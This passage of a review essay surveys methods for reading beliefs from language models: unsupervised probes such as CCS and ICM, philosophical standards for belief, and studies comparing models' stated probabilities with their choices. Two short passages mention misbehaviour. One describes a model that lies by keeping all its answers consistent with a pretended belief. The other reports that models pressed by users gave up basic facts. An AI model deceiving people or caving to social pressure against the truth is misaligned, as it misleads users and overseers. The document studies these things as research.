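Better normalization can help in such cases. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) proposes sorting the activations into clusters and normalizing each cluster separately, to remove distractions like the added words. But this still relies on truth being the most prominent difference left. Farquhar and colleagues predicted that more sophisticated consistency tests would face the same difficulty, because representing what many different people believe helps a model predict human writing, and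 those people's beliefs can be consistent too.

### Does the objection reach newer methods?

The most successful later method does not use a probe. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, introduced Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), which searches for a set of true-or-false labels that fit together according to the model. It gives each set a score:

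score = α × (mutual predictability) − (number of contradictions)

For each labelled example, ICM shows the model all the others and takes the logarithm of the probability the model gives that example's label. The sum of these logarithms measures mutual predictability, and α sets its weight in the score. The search starts with a few random labels, usually eight. It then labels one example at a time, repairs any contradictions, and usually keeps the change only if the score improves.

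Wen and colleagues accept that many features besides truth are logically consistent, and propose mutual predictability to solve this problem. They compared models trained on ICM's labels with models trained on human-provided labels, and also ran CCS. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Task | CCS | ICM | Human-provided labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking solutions to maths problems | 67.0 | 77.0 | 78.1 |
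| Recognizing common misconceptions | 63.0 | 90.9 | 92.0 |
| Choosing the more helpful and harmless reply | 53.0 | 68.0 | 65.5 |

Levinstein and Herrmann's objection concerns formal coherence, but ICM also uses what a model has learned from human writing about how people use words. Its prompts contain "I think this Claim is", followed by "True" or "False". Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026) give a theoretical account along these lines in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*. They prove that, when some labels are available, favouring answers that are jointly predictable under a pretrained model gives the best guarantee of accuracy within a broad family of methods. The guarantee is limited by how closely the pretrained model approximates the process that produces the correct answers. They offer only a conjecture for training without labels.

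A similar objection applies to ICM, because what is predictable to a pretrained model may be what people usually call true. Wen and colleagues showed that ICM depends on what is already salient to the model. When they invented a preference for poems that mention the sun, ICM did no better than chance at finding it. Conversely, a widespread error could be so salient that ICM finds it instead of the truth.

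The misconceptions task should be good evidence against this worry, since popular belief and truth differ there. However, Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues found in *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques* that the test leaked information about the answers. ICM's check for contradictions used the correct labels to decide which answers to a question had to share a label, so one obviously false answer could determine how the others were labelled. The leak probably doesn't explain the whole result, because Wen and colleagues found that accuracy fell only moderately without the check. But Shrivastava and colleagues also had trouble reproducing ICM on two other tasks. On one, label accuracy rose to about 75 per cent and then fell to about 46.

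In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested label-free methods on harder data. They used CCS and a method related to ICM that takes less compute and repeatedly feeds a model's own labels back to it. They did not test ICM itself. When a character in the prompt endorsed one of two solutions to a maths problem at random, most methods lost more than ten percentage points of accuracy. When the prompt asked whether politicians' statements were factually correct, nearly all the methods sorted them more by political leaning than by accuracy.

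Canavan and colleagues also mixed maths solutions with political value judgements, which have no agreed answer. A good method should assign high confidence to its answers on the maths and low confidence to those on the politics. Every label-free method they tried assigned about the same confidence to both.

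## Whether models have beliefs, and what a belief representation must do

Some critics think probes cannot find beliefs in a language model because it is not the kind of thing that has them. In 2021, Emily Bender and colleagues called such a model a "stochastic parrot" that stitches word forms together by probability, with no reference to meaning. Murray Shanahan argued in 2022 that a bare language model only calculates which words are likely to follow which others, so nothing inside it can be sensitive to truth. He thinks a model contains knowledge only in the sense that an encyclopedia does. Someone might say that Wikipedia knew that Burundi was south of Rwanda, but they wouldn't mean it literally.

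Levinstein and Herrmann reply that this argument confuses a system's goal with its means of reaching it. An investor may care only about profit, but still needs beliefs about how companies will perform. Natural selection favoured whatever helped our ancestors reproduce, and keeping track of the truth often did. It could likewise help a model predict text.

The reply shows that training on prediction could produce beliefs, but not that it has. Levinstein and Herrmann cite work on environments where true beliefs bring no advantage, and on others where an organism does better with a fixed response than by forming beliefs. How closely predicting text resembles those environments is an empirical question. They also don't answer the critics' point that a language model's predictions may not come from any model of the world. To make progress on this, they suggest studying the latent variables behind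 the predictions. These are unobserved quantities that help predict observed ones, as a coin's bias helps predict its tosses.

Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Rational?*, raise an objection that the investor example does not meet. They grant that models represent the world, but hold that a belief is a kind of representation that is defective if it is false. Someone who falsely believes that they are the head chef at a French restaurant has made a mistake, but someone who only imagines it has not. In a model trained only on text, the internal states serve to predict text, so a false but simpler picture of the world would not be defective if it predicted the text better. They conclude that such models generally have no beliefs, but that chatbots might, because the people who rate a chatbot's answers during training can reward truthfulness.

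This argument may count against human beliefs too. Evolution would also have favoured a falsehood that helped our ancestors reproduce, yet human beliefs still count as defective when they are false. If human beliefs can aim at truth even though evolution did not, a text predictor's states might too. Hofweber and colleagues accept that it is unclear exactly what makes truth the standard for a state. They also note that human raters can reward only what they believe to be true.

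### The uncle who is always wrong

Even if a model has beliefs, an accurate probe may not reveal them. Levinstein and Herrmann imagine a forecaster who earns money for accurate predictions of share prices and relies entirely on an uncle's advice. The uncle is always wrong, so the forecaster reverses whatever he says. The forecasts are accurate, but they are the opposite of what the uncle believes. Similarly, a probe is trained to match the labels, regardless of how the model uses the information.

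Levinstein and Herrmann use three conditions from a 2023 paper by Jacqueline Harding to explain what has gone wrong. For a pattern of activations to represent a property, the pattern must carry information about the property, the model must use the pattern to do its task, and the pattern must be able to misrepresent the property. The forecasts carry information about share prices, but the uncle does not use them. He buys shares based on his own bad predictions.

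A probe might even succeed by detecting something other than a belief. Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, point out that if a model had desires, and desired true things more strongly than false ones, a probe could tell true statements from false ones by detecting how strong those desires were.

### Four standards

Herrmann and Levinstein designed their four standards to identify a representation that functions as a belief inside the model and is useful to the people studying it.

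Accuracy requires the probe's readings to be mostly true on questions whose answers we would expect the model to know, because true beliefs should help explain why models perform so well. If a representation were usually wrong without harming the model's performance, calling it a belief would explain nothing. Experimenters can test accuracy with statements whose truth is settled, just as someone translating an unknown language might start with sentences about whether it is raining rather than about monetary policy. Herrmann and Levinstein considered requiring only that beliefs be reasonable given the model's training, since a developer could give a model false beliefs by controlling its training data. They decided against this because it is hard to say what a model should reasonably believe after training on most of the internet. Accuracy alone is not enough, because other properties coincide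 with truth on settled statements.

Coherence requires the beliefs to fit together. The method must also work on compound sentences. If it can read a belief about "Paris is in France" and another about "Proust was a French author", it should be able to read one about the two joined by "and", in either order. It should give the same result for "the cup is to the right of the dog" and "the dog is to the left of the cup"; otherwise we could not say what the model believed about the cup. Testing for coherence needs no labels. Nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even or odd, but a probe that assigns 0.9 to both claims has failed. The difficulty, as with CCS, is that many properties other than truth are coherent.

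Uniformity requires the same way of reading beliefs to work across subjects. An experimenter can test this by training a probe on statements about cities and trying it on statements about plants. If the truth direction for plants were perpendicular or opposite to the one for cities, the representation would not be uniform. A uniform representation would let people read beliefs on subjects where they have no labels. But a direction that tracked what is commonly believed, rather than what the model believes, could be just as uniform.

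Herrmann and Levinstein acknowledge that uniformity is a pragmatic requirement. A model might track truth in a piecemeal way that no single probe could detect. It would then have beliefs in some sense, but not a representation of them that we could easily use. Whether a representation counts as uniform also depends on the tools available. Marks and Tegmark found that probes worked better at later layers as sentences became more complex. If researchers had a theory of which layer to read for which sentence, beliefs represented across several layers could still count as uniform.

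Use requires the model to rely on the representation when it works out what to write. Suppose a user says that it is raining, that they don't want to get wet, and that they can take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple. The model recommends the umbrella. The experimenter then pushes the activation for "umbrellas help keep people dry" along the truth direction towards falsity. If the model now recommends the newspaper, which offers some protection, its advice has got worse in the way we would expect if it had lost the belief. If it recommends the apple, the push might just have disrupted the model.

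The umbrella example is hypothetical, and it would be hard to test because the sentence about umbrellas does not appear in the user's message. The experimenter would first have to find out whether and where the model represents that sentence. Marks and Tegmark ran a simpler test, in which they asked a model whether a statement was true and altered its activations to see whether the answer changed. Their test shows an effect on the model's verdicts, but it does not show whether the model's advice would also change.

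Use alone is not enough either, because models use many representations that are not beliefs. If an experimenter changes the representation of the word "People" from plural to singular, the model should become more likely to continue with "is" than "are", but a representation of grammatical number is not a belief. Use is also harder to test for beliefs than for grammar, because the effect of a belief depends on the model's other states. For example, true beliefs would help an honest model inform people and a dishonest one deceive them.

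All four standards come in degrees. Herrmann and Levinstein set no minimum threshold and give no rule for weighing one standard against another. They leave open whether beliefs must be stable over time. They think it might be reasonable to expect some stability within a conversation, but they consider the methods for measuring it too undeveloped to justify adding a requirement.

### Tests of the standards

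In *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, Mendozza and Søgaard (2026) applied all four standards. They trained linear probes on whole activations and on the outputs of single attention heads, the units within a layer that move information between tokens. In large models, the probes were highly accurate. Pushing activations along the probes' directions reliably changed what the models did, and training on varied data produced directions that stayed consistent across subjects. Coherence was only moderate. The results were particularly encouraging for single heads. They conclude that models can have beliefs on some functionalist accounts, which identify a belief by the role it plays.

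The result on use goes further than the 2023 experiments, which measured only how well probes could classify statements. It also bears on the uncle example, because it shows that the directions affect the model's answers as well as the probe's classifications. But a direction for "accepted by experts" could also be accurate, carry over between subjects and change a model's answers, so meeting the standards does not remove the objection about labels. The standards also set no pass mark, so we can't tell whether moderate coherence is enough.

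Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, took up the question of stability. Suppose a model gives equal support to "Paris is in France" and "Oslo is in Norway", but also finds "Oslo is in Sweden" plausible. Its belief about Oslo is then the more fragile of the two. To measure this for a believed statement P, Dies and colleagues considered every other statement x that the model did not reject:

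stability of P = (number of x for which Pr(P given x) > t) / (total number of x)

Here t is the lowest probability of truth the probe gave to any statement it classified as believed. To estimate the probability of P given x, they fed the model sentences of the form "Given x, P" and probed the activations.

Across 12 models, typical stability was 0.88 for the locations of cities, 0.74 for the meanings of words and 0.71 for the uses of medicines. Stability also predicted behaviour. When Dies and colleagues compared beliefs with similar probabilities, the less stable ones shifted more under repeated challenges in 83 per cent of model-subject combinations. The probabilities were seldom perfectly coherent, but small adjustments usually made them so. The study used the three-label probe of Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad, so the doubt about what the label "neither" captures applies here too. It also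 measures how well a belief holds up given the model's other beliefs, not whether it lasts over time.

Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla (2026), in *Do LLMs have core beliefs?*, examined whether models' beliefs last through a conversation. They pressed 16 models to give up basic facts, such as 2 + 2 = 4, by appealing to friendship or general scepticism rather than to evidence. In some of these conversations, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 3.7 ended up saying that the Earth is flat. Some newer models held out longer. But the study looked only at what the models wrote, and a model might agree with a user while its internal representation of the fact stays the same.

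### Do models act on what they say they believe?

Other researchers have compared models' stated beliefs with their choices instead of examining activations. Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025), in *Incoherent Beliefs & Inconsistent Actions in Large Language Models*, asked seven models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, how likely various future events were. They then showed the models a prediction market's odds and asked them to bet. A model that gives an event a 60 per cent chance should bet against it if the market's odds imply 70 per cent. The models bet on the side their own beliefs favoured at most 79 per cent of the time, and the GPT models often did so less than half the time. Yet the bets followed some pattern other than the one the stated beliefs would predict, since each model tended to bet the same way when Pal and colleagues changed the payoff it was supposed to maximize.

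Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Act Like Rational Agents?*, say their study puts the use standard into practice, although they tested stated probabilities rather than activations. They asked models for the probability that a patient had a condition and, in a separate conversation, for a diagnosis. Their tests assume nothing about a model's preferences, which avoids the old problem that a model can't be paid for a good forecast.

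The main test measures whether knowing if the patient is ill helps to predict the model's diagnosis, once the model's stated probability is known. It should not help if that probability contains everything the model has worked out about whether the patient is ill. By one statistical measure, it helped in all 16 combinations of model and medical task, so the models' choices must have drawn on information that their stated probabilities left out. The effect was often small, with predictions improving by less than 5 per cent in nine of the 16 combinations. Yamin and colleagues also found that the models whose choices best fitted their stated probabilities were not always the most coherent, which suggests that a model can do well on use and badly on coherence.

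Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, don't assume that any single answer expresses the model's belief. They gave each model 500 cases in each of three areas: screening for kidney disease, predicting the results of social science experiments, and Werewolf, a game in which players try to work out who is secretly the werewolf. For each case they asked 16 questions that all depended on one unknown, such as whether a certain player was the werewolf. Some questions asked for a probability and others for a decision, such as a vote or a bet. Smolin and Wilder then supposed that one number z, the model's degree of belief, lay behind all the answers. For a yes-or-no decision,

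log-odds of choosing yes = a + b × (log-odds of z)

where b is positive, so a stronger belief always makes "yes" more likely. They inferred z from some of a model's answers and used it to predict the rest.

For highly capable models, the predictions ranked answers correctly about 80 to 95 per cent of the time. They remained accurate for decisions framed in new ways and for areas Smolin and Wilder had left out when fitting the formula. Weaker models were much less predictable. For the best models, a single stated probability gave over 90 per cent of the predictive performance of all the other answers combined.

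This is a much closer match between what models say and what they choose than Pal and colleagues found, though the studies used different tasks and different models. Smolin and Wilder found that weaker models often needed more confidence to act when the same decision was presented as a bet, and that such effects were largely absent in the strongest models, such as GPT-5.6 Terra.

### Is behaviour still too thin to go on?

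Herrmann and Levinstein's case for looking inside models rests partly on the premise that models do not plan ahead and do little except output token probabilities. Smolin and Wilder weaken that premise by inferring useful degrees of belief from written answers alone. Models that act as agents provide more evidence of their beliefs. If an agent repairs one part of a program and leaves another alone, its choice is evidence of where it believes the fault is. However, Smolin and Wilder tested only one-off decisions, so they have not shown that their method works for long tasks.

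A careful liar could also go undetected even if we had more behavioural evidence. A model pretending to think a player innocent could answer all 16 questions to fit the pretence, and the method would then identify the pretended belief as the model's real one. The possibility of such deception remains a reason to examine a model's internals.

A model's beliefs may also change as it reasons. Smolin and Wilder had two models write several separate lines of reasoning about the same case, then asked for a probability several times after each. About half of the variation in the answers depended on which line of reasoning preceded them. It may therefore be more useful to attribute some beliefs to a model in a particular conversation than to the model in general. A probe that reads a bare statement may also miss what the model would come to believe after thinking about it.

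### What would count as a degree of belief?

Hofweber and colleagues propose a way to read credences from a model's next-token probabilities. The experimenter asks "Is it the case that p?", adds up the probabilities of all the ways to say yes, and does the same for all the ways to say no. Then

credence in p = yes / (yes + no)

If a model gives a total probability of 0.6 to answers that mean yes and 0.2 to answers that mean no, with the remaining 0.2 going to evasions and irrelevant replies, its credence is 0.6 / 0.8, or 0.75. Hofweber and colleagues say this method will not work for a model that has learned to lie.

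Keeling and Street consider the same rule and reject it. It leaves out replies such as "probably" and "unsure", which also express an attitude to the claim, and there is no obvious way to combine a 70 per cent probability of "yes" with a 12 per cent probability of "probably". Hofweber and colleagues exclude such replies on purpose, so that they can check whether a model's expressions of confidence match its credence. That is a reasonable answer to the first objection, but Keeling and Street also object that models give different probabilities when the same question is worded differently, and the rule offers no reason to prefer one wording.

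Keeling and Street conclude that models plausibly have credences, but that the evidence is inconclusive and the usual ways of measuring credences may be unreliable. Smolin and Wilder's results partly answer this worry by showing that capable models' stated probabilities are a good guide to their choices. But Keeling and Street use "credence" to mean a mental state that helps cause behaviour, whereas Smolin and Wilder's z is a number that predicts it. Smolin and Wilder accept that a sceptic could grant all their results and still deny that models have beliefs.

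Levinstein and the philosopher Simon Goldstein take a position between these views. They argue that language models have robust internal representations, but they leave open whether models have the robust dispositions to act that beliefs and desires are supposed to explain. *Interpretability Propositional and Mechanistic Needs Behavior* contrasts this approach with its own, which puts carrying information and guiding action on a single list of features that make a state a belief. On Goldstein and Levinstein's approach, a probe could help show that a model represents Paris as being in France before anyone has settled whether the model has a mind. On the single-list approach, the same result would be only part of the evidence that the model believes that Paris is in France.
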